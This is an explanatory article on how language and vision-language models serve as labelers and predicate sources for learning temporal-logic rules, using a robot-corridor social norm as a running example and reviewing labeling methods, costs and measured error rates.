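# Language and vision-language models as labelers and vocabulary sources for rule learning

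## What are the parts of such a system, and why put a foundation model in it?

Rule learning is machine learning that produces an explicit rule in the form of a logical formula, a short program, or an automaton (a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to the next). People can read, debate and edit such a rule, unlike the weights of a neural network. Because rules are written in words, something has to turn each camera image into statements before a rule can apply to it. In recent years researchers have used foundation models for this step. These are large models, trained on broad data, that people use for many tasks without retraining them. The relevant ones here are language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text.

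Suppose a robot shares an office corridor with people and records what they do. From the recordings, it should learn not to walk between two people who are talking, a norm that nobody has written down for it. Roboticists know this norm well. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) lists not passing through a group among the norms a robot should follow, with the caveat that the robot must first be able to tell who forms a group.

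### Words, labels and traces

A proposition is a statement that is true or false of one observation, such as "someone passes between the talkers". A predicate is a proposition with open places for objects, such as Between(x, a, b). Filling those places with particular people gives a ground atom, such as Between(Ana, Bo, Chen). The vocabulary is the set of predicates or propositions that a rule may mention, so a rule cannot include anything outside it, even something obvious to a person watching.

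The labeler, or labeling function, is whatever maps a raw observation to the truth values of the propositions. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) writes it in the usual way as L: S → 2^P, where S is the set of environment states, P is the set of propositions, and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. L returns the subset of propositions that hold in a given state. There are far fewer subsets than states. With three propositions, every camera frame maps to one of eight subsets, and any differences between frames that map to the same subset are lost.

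Running the labeler on each step of an episode produces a trace. For example, a five-second clip with one step per second might show two people talking while a passer-by squeezes behind one of them. By the time the passer-by reaches the far end, the conversation is over.

| Proposition | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t: two people are talking | true | true | true | true | false |
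| p: someone passes between talkers | false | false | false | false | false |
| e: the passer-by is at the far end | false | false | false | false | true |

Temporal logic adds operators over time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Four of them do most of the work:

- X f ("next") is true when f holds at the following step. X t is true at step 1, because t holds at step 2.
- F f ("eventually") is true when f holds now or at some later step. F e is true at step 1.
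- G f ("always") is true when f holds now and at every later step. G t is false at step 1, because the talk has stopped by step 5.
- f U g ("until") is true when g holds now or at some later step and f holds at every step before that. t U e is true at step 1.

A formula is true of a whole trace when it is true at step 1. "Until" is stricter than the English word. If the passer-by never got to the far end, t U e would be false even if the two people talked through the whole clip. Step 5 has no next step, so *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) makes X f false there, while *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) keeps two versions of the operator, one false at the last step and one true.

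The corridor norm is G not p. The trace in the table satisfies it, but would violate it if p were true at step 3.

### How a learner finds the rule

The rule learner searches symbolically for a formula, program or automaton that fits the labeled data. In the standard problem for temporal logic, as Bathie and colleagues state it, the learner is given a set of positive traces and a set of negative traces and must find the smallest formula that is true of every positive trace and of no negative one. Size is the number of nodes in the formula's syntax tree, so G not p has size three. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) solves this by turning it into a series of yes-or-no problems in propositional logic, which a standard solver can handle. Other learners list formulas from small to large and test each one.

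In the corridor data, an observer has marked clips as fine when people went round the talkers and rude when someone barged through. The search would then go roughly as follows. It first tries single propositions, which fail because a bare p concerns only step 1, when nobody has reached the talkers yet. At size two it reaches F p, which is true of exactly the rude clips instead of the fine ones. At size three it reaches G not p, which is true of exactly the fine clips, and stops.

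A short rule that fits the traces can still be wrong. Suppose that everyone who barged through was also carrying a box, that nobody else was, and that "someone is carrying a box" is in the vocabulary. Then "never carry a box" fits just as well and is just as short. To choose between such rules, Roy and Huang construct a trace on which two candidates disagree (here, a person with a box who goes round) and ask a human teacher whether that behavior is acceptable. With a simulated teacher, their learner identified all 36 target formulas when it compared all rival candidates, and on average it needed fewer than seven questions beyond an initial ten traces.

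Often there are no rude clips, only recordings of people behaving normally. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) worked on that case in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. An empty formula such as "always true" fits any behavior, so they prefer formulas that the observed behavior satisfies much better than random behavior in the same environment would, and they penalize complexity.

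### What earlier learners took for granted

All of these methods begin with traces and don't address where the traces come from. Kasenberg and Scheutz write the propositions and the labeling function into the definition of the environment, and nine years later *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) still starts from a fixed vocabulary and a known labeling function. Most work on noisy data also takes the traces as given. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) observe that earlier learners allowed for a wrong verdict on a trace but assumed the trace itself was correct.

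In practice, an engineer wrote the labeler by hand for each environment, and Parac and colleagues point out that it often read the environment's internal state. This is easy in a simulator, because the program that draws the people already stores their positions and the directions they face. "Between" also has a ready-made definition. *Detecting socially interacting groups using f-formation* (2021) describes how people in conversation arrange themselves around a shared empty region, the o-space, to which they have equal, direct and exclusive access. Proposition p then becomes a short geometric test of whether a third person is inside that region.

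No such state is available in a real corridor. Grouping people by how close they stand matches human judgment poorly, although the 2022 paper on crowd navigation metrics suggested that a penalty for invading personal space covers the norm to some extent, since group members usually leave no gap to walk through. For *GSON*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected 100 scenes of people queuing, walking, talking and taking photographs, and had annotators mark who belonged with whom. Clustering people by position recovered the groups correctly in 10.8 to 14.8 percent of cases. GPT-4o, a VLM from 2024, reached 77.8 percent on the same images with each person outlined and numbered. The gap makes sense, because whether two people are talking is judged from gaze, posture and what they are holding, and coordinates contain little of that information.

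Better detectors would not solve everything, though. In another clip, two people are talking, a passer-by hesitates, one of the talkers waves them through, and the passer-by walks between the two. The observer marks the clip as fine.

With the vocabulary t, p and e, this clip can have the same trace as a rude one, with p true at step 3. One copy of the trace is then positive and the other negative, so no formula of any size can be true of the first and false of the second. Neither more search nor perfect labels would help. A learner that tolerates a few misfits will treat the clip as an observer error, which is the worst outcome because the clip is the only evidence that the norm has an exception.

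The repair is to add a new proposition, w = "a talker waves the passer-by through". The learner can then find (G not p) or ((not p) U w), which means that either nobody ever passes between the talkers or nobody does so before a wave. This rule is still slightly too permissive, since one wave lets everyone through for the rest of the clip, but a person can read it, notice the fault and fix it.

### Two jobs for a foundation model

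A foundation model can serve as a labeler, a proposer, or both. As a labeler, it decides which propositions hold in an observation, which can be done in several ways. As a proposer, it suggests new predicates when the existing list is too short. Adding predicates to make a better rule possible is called predicate invention.

Recent systems divide the work differently. Parac and colleagues use a language model to turn written task descriptions into both the propositions and a reward machine, an automaton that rewards a robot for reaching each stage of a task. A VLM then labels the images. In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) have a VLM describe a video using only a fixed list of eleven predicates for handling objects, such as Grasped and Released. If something important is not on the list, the VLM must record it in a "missing concepts" field and may not make up a predicate.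 On the waving clip, such a system should report that the list lacks a predicate for a gesture of permission, and a person would decide what to do about it. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) gives a VLM more freedom to propose candidate predicates, and a search then keeps the useful ones.

A dedicated network could do the labeling instead of a foundation model, but someone would have to supply labels for every proposition, including each new one. One can also train the network from final outcomes alone and hope that sensible symbols emerge. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) trains the labeler and the automaton together this way, using only rewards. The method works on small navigation tasks, but the learned symbols have no names, and the experimenters had to supply the correct number of symbols.

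A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a named symbol. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that train a network through a fixed program with foundation models that are prompted to extract the symbols. The trained systems won on three of five benchmarks and the prompted models on two. The intermediate symbols could be checked on three benchmarks. There, on problems that a trained system got right and a prompted one got wrong, the trained system had the correct symbols at most 16 percent of the time. In the other cases it reached the correct answer through incorrect symbols, such as calling a leaf edge serrated when most human judges would not. A prompted model gets the meaning of "serrated" from its general training, and the program's answers are not used to adjust it.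 I find this the best argument for using a prompted model as a labeler, although it comes from a position paper and from models that are now old. It shows that one cause of wrong labels is absent, but not that the labels are right.

### The pipeline in order

Put together, the steps run as follows.

1. Observe. The robot records clips of the corridor. Someone sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable, or the clips simply show what people do.
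2. Propose. A person or a foundation model writes down the predicates worth tracking: Talking(a, b), Between(x, a, b), perhaps WavesThrough(a, x).
3. Label. The labeler goes through each clip and produces a trace. From here on the learner works with the traces and never sees the clips.
4. Search. The rule learner looks for a small formula that fits. If two clips have the same trace and opposite verdicts, the work goes back to step 2, with that pair of clips as a clue to what is missing.
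5. Apply. In a new corridor the labeler labels what the camera sees now, and the robot checks its planned move against the rule.

The system runs the labeler on the training clips and then on every new scene for as long as the robot operates. A wrong label during training can distort the rule, and one during operation can make the robot misapply a good rule. Labeling new scenes also has to be fast. GPT-4o took about four seconds per query in tests by Luo and colleagues, so their robot queries a model only on selected frames and tracks people by other means in between. When the robot learns by acting, Parac and colleagues train a small classifier to imitate the VLM's labels.

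### Translating, learning and asking

Three uses of foundation models look alike from a distance, because each can end with a robot walking round a conversation.

In translation, a person who already knows the norm types it as a sentence, such as "never walk between people who are talking", and a model converts it into the formula G not p, where G means "always" and p means "the robot is walking between people who are talking". *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) breaks the conversion into a set of questions with pre-defined answers, so that a small classifier can do it on the robot. Translation doesn't discover norms, so if the person forgets the exception for waving, the formula will lack it too.

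Learning starts from behavior. Nobody states the norm, and the formula has to earn its place by fitting the clips.

A robot can ask a VLM which path to take instead of using a formula. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a robot computes several collision-free paths, draws them on the camera image, and sends the picture to a VLM with an instruction to pick the path that follows common social conventions. In a test with two people walking and talking, the robot stayed out of the space between them in all three trials. The model also returns a one-sentence reason for its choice, but that reason doesn't constrain later choices. The model judges each new image afresh, so there is no rule to correct if it chooses badly.

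Real systems mix these. GSON, built by Luo and colleagues, uses a model as a labeler and then applies a hand-written rule to avoid every group the model finds, so it does not learn its rule. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is rigid, because cutting through a queue may be more acceptable than interrupting a chat, and their yes-or-no group label cannot express the difference. *Video2STL* is between translating and learning. Its VLM writes formulas from its own description of a video, and the system then uses successful robot runs to set the numerical thresholds and remove formulas that do not fit.

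Of the three, learning promises the most to anyone who wants to inspect a machine's norms, because it produces a readable rule from evidence. But as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, an explanation in terms of symbols is faithful to the symbolic computation without explaining how the neural network produced the symbols. In the corridor, anyone can check the three-symbol rule G not p, but a model with billions of weights determines whether p is true of a particular scene.

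Can people inspect what such a system has learned and correct it when it is wrong, or has the part that nobody can read only moved from the rule to the labels?

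## How does a model decide whether a proposition holds in an observation?

At step 3 of the corridor clip, the passer-by squeezes behind one of the talkers. The labeler receives the camera frame from that moment and should return true for t, since two people are talking, and false for p, since nobody passes between them. p is harder to label because, depending on the camera's position, the passer-by may appear in the gap between the talkers in the image while walking a meter behind it. Researchers have several methods for getting the two truth values from the frame, which differ in speed and in how much a person can check afterwards.

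### Comparing the image with a sentence

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on images and their captions pushed the embeddings of matching pairs toward the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how well a sentence fits an image. A labeler built on CLIP takes a frame and a sentence such as "a person walks between two people who are talking", computes one similarity, and returns true if it is above a threshold.

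The raw similarity between an image and a sentence is hard to interpret by itself, so *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) compares the sentence with other sentences. Each sentence's probability is exp(s/τ), where s is its similarity to the image, divided by the sum of exp(s/τ) over all the sentences in the set. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probability. The label is true if the probability exceeds a threshold.

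Suppose the frame scores 0.27 against "walks between", 0.25 against "walks around" and 0.18 against "an empty corridor", with τ = 0.01. The probability of "walks between" is then 0.88, and a threshold of 0.8 makes p true. Adding a fourth sentence, "three people stand in a corridor", which also scores 0.27, lowers the probability to 0.47 and makes p false, although the picture and the sentence for p have not changed. Checking such a label therefore requires the full list of competing sentences.

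This kind of comparison is fast, taking about 5 milliseconds per frame in *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026), against about two seconds when a VLM first writes a caption. *Reward-Zero* uses the score to reward robots for progress. In a small test on simulated tasks, the score rose between successive stages 72 percent of the time. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) observes that CLIP embeddings register cuts, camera motion and the presence of objects but miss fine changes in pose or interaction. Going between two people instead of behind them is a fine change of this kind. *RT-NeuS* therefore uses similarity only to discard irrelevant frames, and a VLM labels the rest.

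### Boxes from a detector

An open-vocabulary object detector takes an image and free-text names of objects, and returns a box around each match with a confidence score. For the corridor frame, the word "person" should produce three boxes. Ordinary code then tests whether one box lies between the other two. In the flat image one may well do so, and the code then wrongly returns true for p. Given an estimate of each person's distance from the camera, the code can work out where the three people are on the floor and return false.

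A person can check every stage of this labeler by looking at the boxes and reading the geometric test. But no box corresponds to "are talking", so t has to come from somewhere else. *FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026), a system that scores AI-generated videos, sends each proposition to a suitable tool. Its tools include object detection, depth estimation and a tool that tells speakers apart, and a multimodal model handles other propositions. A model also picks the tool, so a bad choice can also cause a wrong label.

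### A yes/no question

Many systems ask a VLM. *NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025), a system for answering questions about long videos, gives the VLM a short window of frames and one proposition, then reads the VLM's scores for the words "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" scores 2.0 and "No" scores 0.5, the standard conversion gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. Shah and colleagues then calibrate these probabilities on held-out examples so that, ideally, the proposition holds in about eight of every ten windows that get 0.8.

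Asking a VLM about one proposition at a time makes it process the same images repeatedly. Liang and colleagues have the VLM process the images once, store the intermediate results, and reuse them to score each proposition separately. *From Pixels to Predicates* puts all the ground atoms into one prompt and has the VLM label each "true", "false" or "unknown". The VLM writes these labels in sequence, so an earlier one can influence later ones.

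A person can read the question and the answer, but there are no intermediate boxes or distances to check. VLMs are also much less accurate on some predicates than on others. In the planning benchmark *ViPlan* (2025), several did far worse on "clear" (nothing lies on top of a block) than on the other predicates, although code can compute "clear" from the answers about "on".

### A description that code can search

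That result suggests asking the model only for simple facts and leaving the rest to code. Do and colleagues take this approach for some of their propositions. A multimodal model first fixes a vocabulary for the video, consisting of the states each object can be in (a door is open or closed) and the verbs that can link two things. For each selected frame, it then fills in a scene graph, a network with people and objects as nodes and relations as labeled links. Code searches the graph to decide whether each of these propositions holds.

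For step 3, the graph might contain a "talk to" link from Ana to Bo and a "walk behind" link from Chen to Bo. The query for t matches any "talk to" link, so it succeeds. The query for p fails because it requires someone who walks between two linked talkers, and the graph contains no such person.

One description of a frame is enough to check many propositions, and a person can compare it with the frame. However, anything the description omits counts as false. If the vocabulary has no verb for waving, no query will find a wave, and the model has to process the images again before anyone can use a proposition about waving.

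### A small copy of the labeler

Parac and Ardon query a VLM in advance on recorded frames and train a small classifier on its answers, so the robot does not have to wait for the VLM while it learns. The classifier takes a frame and returns a probability for every proposition at once.

*STRIPS-WM* (2026) trains a classifier of this type, although its labels come from an earlier learning stage instead of a VLM. One term in its training objective pushes every output away from the cut-off between true and false. This gives a planner the definite truth values it needs, but it also makes doubtful frames harder to recognize afterwards. A small network trained on a VLM's labels also learns the VLM's consistent mistakes. If the VLM regularly labeled squeezing behind a talker as "between", the network learns that as the meaning of p, and it has no question or description for a person to read.

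### Passages of text

When the observations are texts, such as written complaints about behavior in the corridor, a language model labels them instead of a VLM. It receives the passage "Ana and Bo were chatting by the lift when Chen hurried past" and the question "Does someone pass between two people who are talking?", and it answers yes or no. The passage is enough to determine t but not p. Writers leave out most of what happened, so a text labeler often gets questions that can't be decided from the passage.

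The model can also extract facts for a program to reason over. Stein and colleagues tested this on short stories about families, where the task is to say how two people are related. The prompted model beat the trained system by 39 percentage points, the largest gap between the two on any of the five benchmarks. In one story, though, the program could not derive the answer even though the prompted model had extracted the correct relations. The trained system got the answer right by inventing the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son.

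### Settings that change the label

Wording affects the label even when the meaning barely changes. Zhang and colleagues describe a finished state ("The cabinet drawer is fully open") instead of giving a command. One frame can show p if it is worded as "someone is in the space between two people who face each other", but "someone passes between" describes a movement. Liang and colleagues average the embeddings of three phrasings so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing alone.

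A raised hand in one frame could be a wave, a greeting or a stretch. Do and colleagues use single frames for facts such as presence and number, and stretches of video for motion. The sampling rate also matters, because someone can walk between two people who are talking in under a second, and one frame per second may miss it. For longer sequences, Parac and Ardon cite evidence that a VLM may score a frame higher just because it comes late in the sequence.

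Some prompts also include information from earlier steps. *From Pixels to Predicates* gives the VLM the previous image, its labels and the action taken between the two images. This should help when a pillar hides someone who was visible a moment earlier, but it also carries any wrong label into the next prompt.

How a system treats "unknown" affects the traces that its learner receives. *From Pixels to Predicates* counts it as false, and Liang and colleagues set every proposition to false in the frames that their filter discards. If a pillar hides the crossing in a rude clip, p is false throughout, and the learner receives a rude clip with a polite clip's trace. The same default can create false violations of rules that require something to happen. Under F w ("someone eventually waves"), if the only wave is hidden, the trace violates the rule even though someone waved. Unless the system stores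 the unknowns, a person who reads the trace cannot tell whether the model judged a proposition false or the value was set by default.

Finally, a system can keep the probabilities instead of rounding them to true or false, but it must then combine them over time. Do and colleagues take the average for "always" and the maximum for "eventually". For "always", other systems take the minimum or the product. The table applies these methods to G not p on two invented clips. In the short one, somebody barges through at one step, where p has probability 0.9, and p has probability 0.1 at the other four steps. In the long one, nobody barges through, and p has probability 0.02 at each of 100 steps.

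| How the steps combine | 5 steps, one clear violation | 100 steps, no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Round each step at 0.5 | false | true |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Averaging the scores can hide one rude act among polite moments, and multiplying them can give a long clip a low score because small doubts accumulate. Do and colleagues raise the second problem against systems that multiply probabilities over many frames, but their own way of combining scores has the first. Probabilities can also cause leakage, where a score carries information that helps predict the verdict but isn't part of the proposition the score is named for.

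### How the questions add up

Liang and colleagues calculate labeling time as the number of frame windows times the number of propositions times the time per query. The number of propositions grows quickly when predicates take arguments.

With six people in the corridor, the predicates Talking(a, b), Between(x, a, b) and WavesThrough(a, x) produce 105 ground atoms per frame. Talking has 15, one for each pair of people. Between has 60, because each pair can be combined with any of the four other people. WavesThrough has 30, because its direction matters. A ten-second clip at three frames per second has 30 frames, so asking about every atom in every frame takes 3,150 questions. At four seconds per question, the time Luo and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, labeling the clip takes three and a half hours. With twelve people, each frame would have 858 atoms, about eight times as many.

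Putting all 105 atoms into one prompt per frame cuts this to 30 queries, or two minutes if a long prompt takes no longer than a short one. Asking in stages also reduces the number of queries. If the answers about Talking show only one pair in conversation, four questions about Between and eight about WavesThrough remain, which brings the total to 27 per frame and 810 overall. However, if the model misses a conversation, the later questions about it are never asked.

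Liang and colleagues measured savings of this kind on long videos averaging 268 windows each. Asking about each proposition separately took 1,206 VLM calls and 550 seconds per video. Batching the propositions cut this to 268 calls and 152 seconds. Skipping irrelevant frames and copying labels between near-identical ones cut it further to 56 calls and 44 seconds, a twelvefold speedup overall. Accuracy on questions about the videos fell slightly, from 61.9 percent with separate calls to 61.2 percent with batching and 60.2 percent with all the changes.

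### Checking formulas on video

The video systems check whether a video satisfies a formula that a person or a language model supplies. They use the same labelers as rule learning, and much of the engineering behind those labelers comes from work on video systems.

In 2023, *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification* used a foundation model's confidence scores to compute its final result, whereas an earlier system had ignored classification errors. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (2024) labeled frames and built an automaton from those that passed a first check. It added a new state for every combination of true and false propositions, so three propositions need eight new states at a time and ten need 1,024.

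Shah and colleagues used this idea to answer questions about videos. In their example, the question is which topping a woman adds to her granola after pouring in hot water and spooning in yogurt. A language model turns the question into propositions and a formula. A VLM labels the video window by window, and the system links the windows into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step between them. Storm, a program that checks formulas against such chains, computes the probability that the video satisfies the formula. The system then cuts out the matching stretch of video and gives it to a VLM, which answers the question.

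On questions about the order of events, this raised one VLM's accuracy from 50.4 to 60.1 percent. When a VLM judged the relevance of each stretch directly, without a formula, accuracy was only 40.1 percent, against 58.3 percent for the full method. Much of the gain depends on the labels. With GPT-4o answering, the method added 8.8 points over the plain model, but only 3.1 points when a different VLM did the labeling and the formulas stayed the same. Shah and colleagues say that the checker is exact once the propositions are right, but that one missed event can make the whole formula fail.

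Their example formula also shows how reading a rule can help someone correct it. It joins "pours" and "spoons" with "and", and puts F only before the topping, so under the usual definitions the woman would have to pour and spoon at the same moment. F(pours and F(spoons and F topping)) would express the intended order. Someone who knows the four operators can find and fix this mistake in a minute by reading the formula, but nobody can do the same with the VLM's answer to "is the woman pouring water?"

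Newer systems use such checks for other purposes. *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) tests generated videos against a formula and uses the result as feedback to improve them. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) uses a formula as a training target for a model that searches videos for evidence. Do and colleagues drop the automaton and score each proposition separately. They also add propositions that the user never wrote, such as that an effect needs its cause. Their scores track human ratings better than earlier evaluators do, by up to 26 percent for physical common sense. A model excludes from the score any proposition whose violation it judges people would not notice. The propositions and timestamps in the report have therefore been filtered by a judgment that is not part of any formula.

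### Learning the symbols without a foundation model

A labeler can also learn what its symbols mean from rewards alone, as in Dewidar and Umili's method. At each step, a network turns the observation into probabilities over a fixed number of symbols. A learned table gives, for each symbol, the chance of moving from one automaton state to another, and a second table turns the resulting state into a predicted reward. Training adjusts the network and both tables together to bring the predictions closer to the rewards the robot received. The robot generally earned more reward with the learned automaton than with a recurrent network, a standard type of network with memory. The advantage was clearest on tasks where the robot had to avoid something at all times, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the immediate penalty for each violation.

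The method needs rewards, a number of symbols and a number of automaton states. The experimenters set the number of symbols to its true value, while the number of states mattered little (5 and 30 gave similar results). In the corridor, the reward could be a complaint whenever the robot cuts through a conversation. The network might then learn that symbol 3 leads to complaints, but a person would have to look through the frames that trigger symbol 3 and guess what they have in common. Training also pushes the network to pick one symbol per step, although t and p can be true together, so three propositions that can hold in any combination would need eight symbols.

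*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) supplies the rule as an automaton and learns only what the symbols look like, from rewards or from one label per sequence. Given G not p and clips marked fine or rude, a network trained this way would learn to recognize whatever makes the rule sort the clips correctly. If, as before, everyone who barged through was also carrying a box, p could come to mean "carries a box". This is called a reasoning shortcut, because the symbol takes on an unintended meaning while the rule still gives the right answers.

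More rules make that less likely. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) gives a network named concepts for each cell of a small grid world, such as "agent", "wall" and "lava", and a complete set of temporal-logic rules for how that world behaves. The only labels are a few yes/no answers per episode, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. The network learned to recognize nearly every concept correctly, even from 50 episodes.

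One rule used in training requires a wall to the agent's right if the agent moves right and stays where it is. A network can satisfy this rule by finding walls, but also by reporting that there is no agent anywhere. Andreoni and colleagues prevent the second by letting the rule correct only the network's predictions about walls. Training worked when they combined truth values by taking the product, but taking the minimum failed with every amount of data tested.

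Supplying this knowledge lets people change the rules without retraining the labeler. When Andreoni and colleagues made a door open and close at every step, they rewrote the rules for the door and kept the network. Their planner solved 94.9 percent of the test cases, compared with 7.2 percent for a purely neural model. The method assumes that every concept is visible in a single image and that nothing happens by chance. It also needs the complete rules in advance, which a robot that is supposed to discover the norms of a corridor does not have. Andreoni and colleagues warn that weaker knowledge may bring reasoning shortcuts back.

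## How often are the labels wrong, and what does a wrong label do to a rule?

A labeler can report that someone passes between the talkers (p) when nobody does, or miss someone who does. The true positive rate is the share of frames where p holds that the labeler marks true, and the false positive rate is the share of frames where p does not hold that it marks true. Most benchmarks instead report a single accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, which can be high even for a useless labeler. In most frames nobody is passing between the talkers, so a labeler that always answered "no" would have high accuracy on p but never catch a violation.

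### Labels with a planner behind them

*ViPlan* measures labels partly by what a planner can do with them. It compares two ways of solving simulated tasks, one where a VLM chooses actions itself from the image and one where it only provides labels. In the labeling setup, the system turns each ground atom into a yes/no question ("Is the agent holding a bowl?"), and a classical planner uses the answers to search for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The system also asks before each action whether its preconditions hold, and afterwards whether its expected effects occurred. If an answer doesn't match, it relabels the scene and replans.

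The benchmark has 75 tasks with colored blocks and 75 household chores, such as sorting books or packing food. Its developers screened 21 open models and ran the full test on the best five. The labeling setup solved 46 percent of the block tasks, compared with 9 percent for models that chose actions directly. On the household chores, the labeling setup solved 5 percent and models that chose actions directly solved 34 percent.

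The household predicates are much harder to label. GPT-5.2, a closed model that the developers tested for reference, gave these results on the hardest household tasks.

| Predicate | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| holding | 98% |
| on top of | 94% |
| inside | 88% |
| next to | 73% |
| reachable | 63% |
| open | 53% |

These figures come from the questions that arose while the system was acting. A run that gets stuck can ask the same question many times, so one repeated mistake may account for much of the measured error. The developers also point out that "next to" and "reachable" need some interpretation, so some of the error may be disagreement between the model and the simulator about how near "next to" is. The word "talking" in a corridor norm would need interpretation too.

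Even very accurate labels may not be accurate enough for a long task. On the hardest block tasks, GPT-5.2 answered 98 percent of questions correctly but solved only 36 percent of the tasks. An episode can need up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can ruin it. If errors were independent, a labeler with 98 percent accuracy would get all 120 answers right about 9 percent of the time, and one with 99 percent accuracy would do so about 30 percent of the time.

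When the developers replaced every image with a blank one, one of the stronger models still solved 24 percent of the household tasks by choosing actions directly, the same share as with the real images. The written goal and general knowledge of households were presumably enough. As a labeler with blank images, it solved none. The higher household score for choosing actions directly is therefore not evidence that models interpret images better that way.

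*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) improves on these scores and reports state-of-the-art results on *ViPlan*. It first has a VLM list the objects in an image, then forces it to choose the object names in every atom from that list. This rules out atoms about objects the VLM never listed and atoms with a column where a block should be, but a well-formed atom can still be false.

### Which predicates fail

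Even recent models are weak at judging spatial relations, and some of their mistakes follow a pattern. *CueClash* (2026) tests five relations (closer, taller, touching, between and fits) on scenes where the flat image sometimes suggests the right answer and sometimes the wrong one. In one scene, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all said a pink cube was too wide to pass between a cylinder and a sphere. Given a to-scale map of the same scene from above, all three said it would fit.

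At low reasoning effort, these models were 18 to 37 percentage points less accurate when the picture suggested the wrong answer than when it suggested the right one. On ordinary photographs, the difference was 10 to 22 points when the object lower in the frame was farther from the camera. The passer-by who squeezes behind a talker at step 3 is such a case, because in the picture they appear to be in the gap.

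Models also confuse which person or object has which role in a relation. *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026) had VLMs list the relations in scenes of robots handling objects. One model's list included the right kind of relation for about 95 percent of the true relations, but its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false relations, was only 0.10 out of 1. The model named plausible relations but attached them to the wrong pairs of objects, or to the right pair in the wrong order. In the corridor example, reversing the order would turn WavesThrough(Ana, Chen) into WavesThrough(Chen, Ana), so a wave from the passer-by would count as permission from a talker. Left and right were easier for the models than depth, support and containment, and "contains" was the hardest.

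Labelers that compare an image with sentences, as CLIP does, barely distinguish which participant has which role. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested three such models on choosing between a correct caption and one with two participants swapped. They chose correctly 60 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The newest models still make such mistakes. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, and their accuracy in judging whether one object is above or below another ranged from 60 to 86 percent. The test set had only 50 cases across several kinds of question, so each figure is based on a few images.

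A model can also score high on a relation by guessing well. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 was right 93 percent of the time on "in front of" but only 76 percent on "left of" and 83 percent on "right of". The paper's explanation is that a model can often guess "in front of" from which words usually occur together, but has to look at the image to tell left from right. A labeler that guesses from what is usual will do worst on unusual scenes, and most norm violations are unusual.

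Models can label states such as "open" and "closed" less accurately than relations. Parac and colleagues had Gemma 4, an open model from 2026, label images of a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, a cube and two locks. The false positive rates below are calculated from the precision, recall and frequencies they report.

| Proposition | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
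|---|---|---|---|
| The cube is inside the drawer | 99.3% | 98.4% | 0.5% |
| The drawer is unlocked | 98.3% | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| The drawer is open | 74.6% | 90.1% | 33% |
| The window is fully open | 59.0% | 40.3% | 30% |

The locks are easy to label because a locked handle is red. Whether a window is fully open depends on how far a panel has slid, and the prompt included the rule that a half-open window does not count. The VLM's answers to the window question were less accurate than always answering "no", which would have been right 64 percent of the time.

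The drawer example shows why negation needs its own check. The VLM recognizes an open drawer nine times out of ten, but it mistakes a closed drawer for an open one in a third of the frames, which matters when a rule needs the drawer to be closed. Some models in *ViPlan*, including the AyaVision family, leaned strongly toward "yes" whatever the image showed, and DeepSeek-VL2 leaned toward "no". A prohibition such as G not p needs a correct "no" in nearly every frame, so a bias toward "yes" damages it most.

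### Seeing and reasoning

A VLM's wrong answer about a scene may come from an error in perception or an error in reasoning. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) separates these errors using simple images and fixed rules. In one task, the answer is "true" if all shapes of the same kind in the image have the same color, and the number of shapes increases from three to five to seven.

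One study compared several setups built on the same small VLM. In one, the VLM names the shapes and colors and a logical circuit applies the rule exactly. In another, the VLM names them and a language model does the reasoning. In a third, the VLM is trained only on images with three shapes and gives final answers directly.

| Shapes in the image | Shapes and colors recognized correctly | Answers, exact rule | Answers, language model reasoning | Answers, VLM trained on answers |
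|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 96% | 58% | 100% |
| 5 | 73% | 90% | 55% | 64% |
| 7 | 62% | 92% | 56% | 58% |

The exact rule and the language model had nearly the same labels as input, so the 36-point gap at seven shapes comes from reasoning errors. The VLM trained on answers was almost perfect on images like its training images but lost nearly all of its advantage when more shapes appeared, so it had evidently learned something other than the rule. These results support using a symbolic program to apply the rule.

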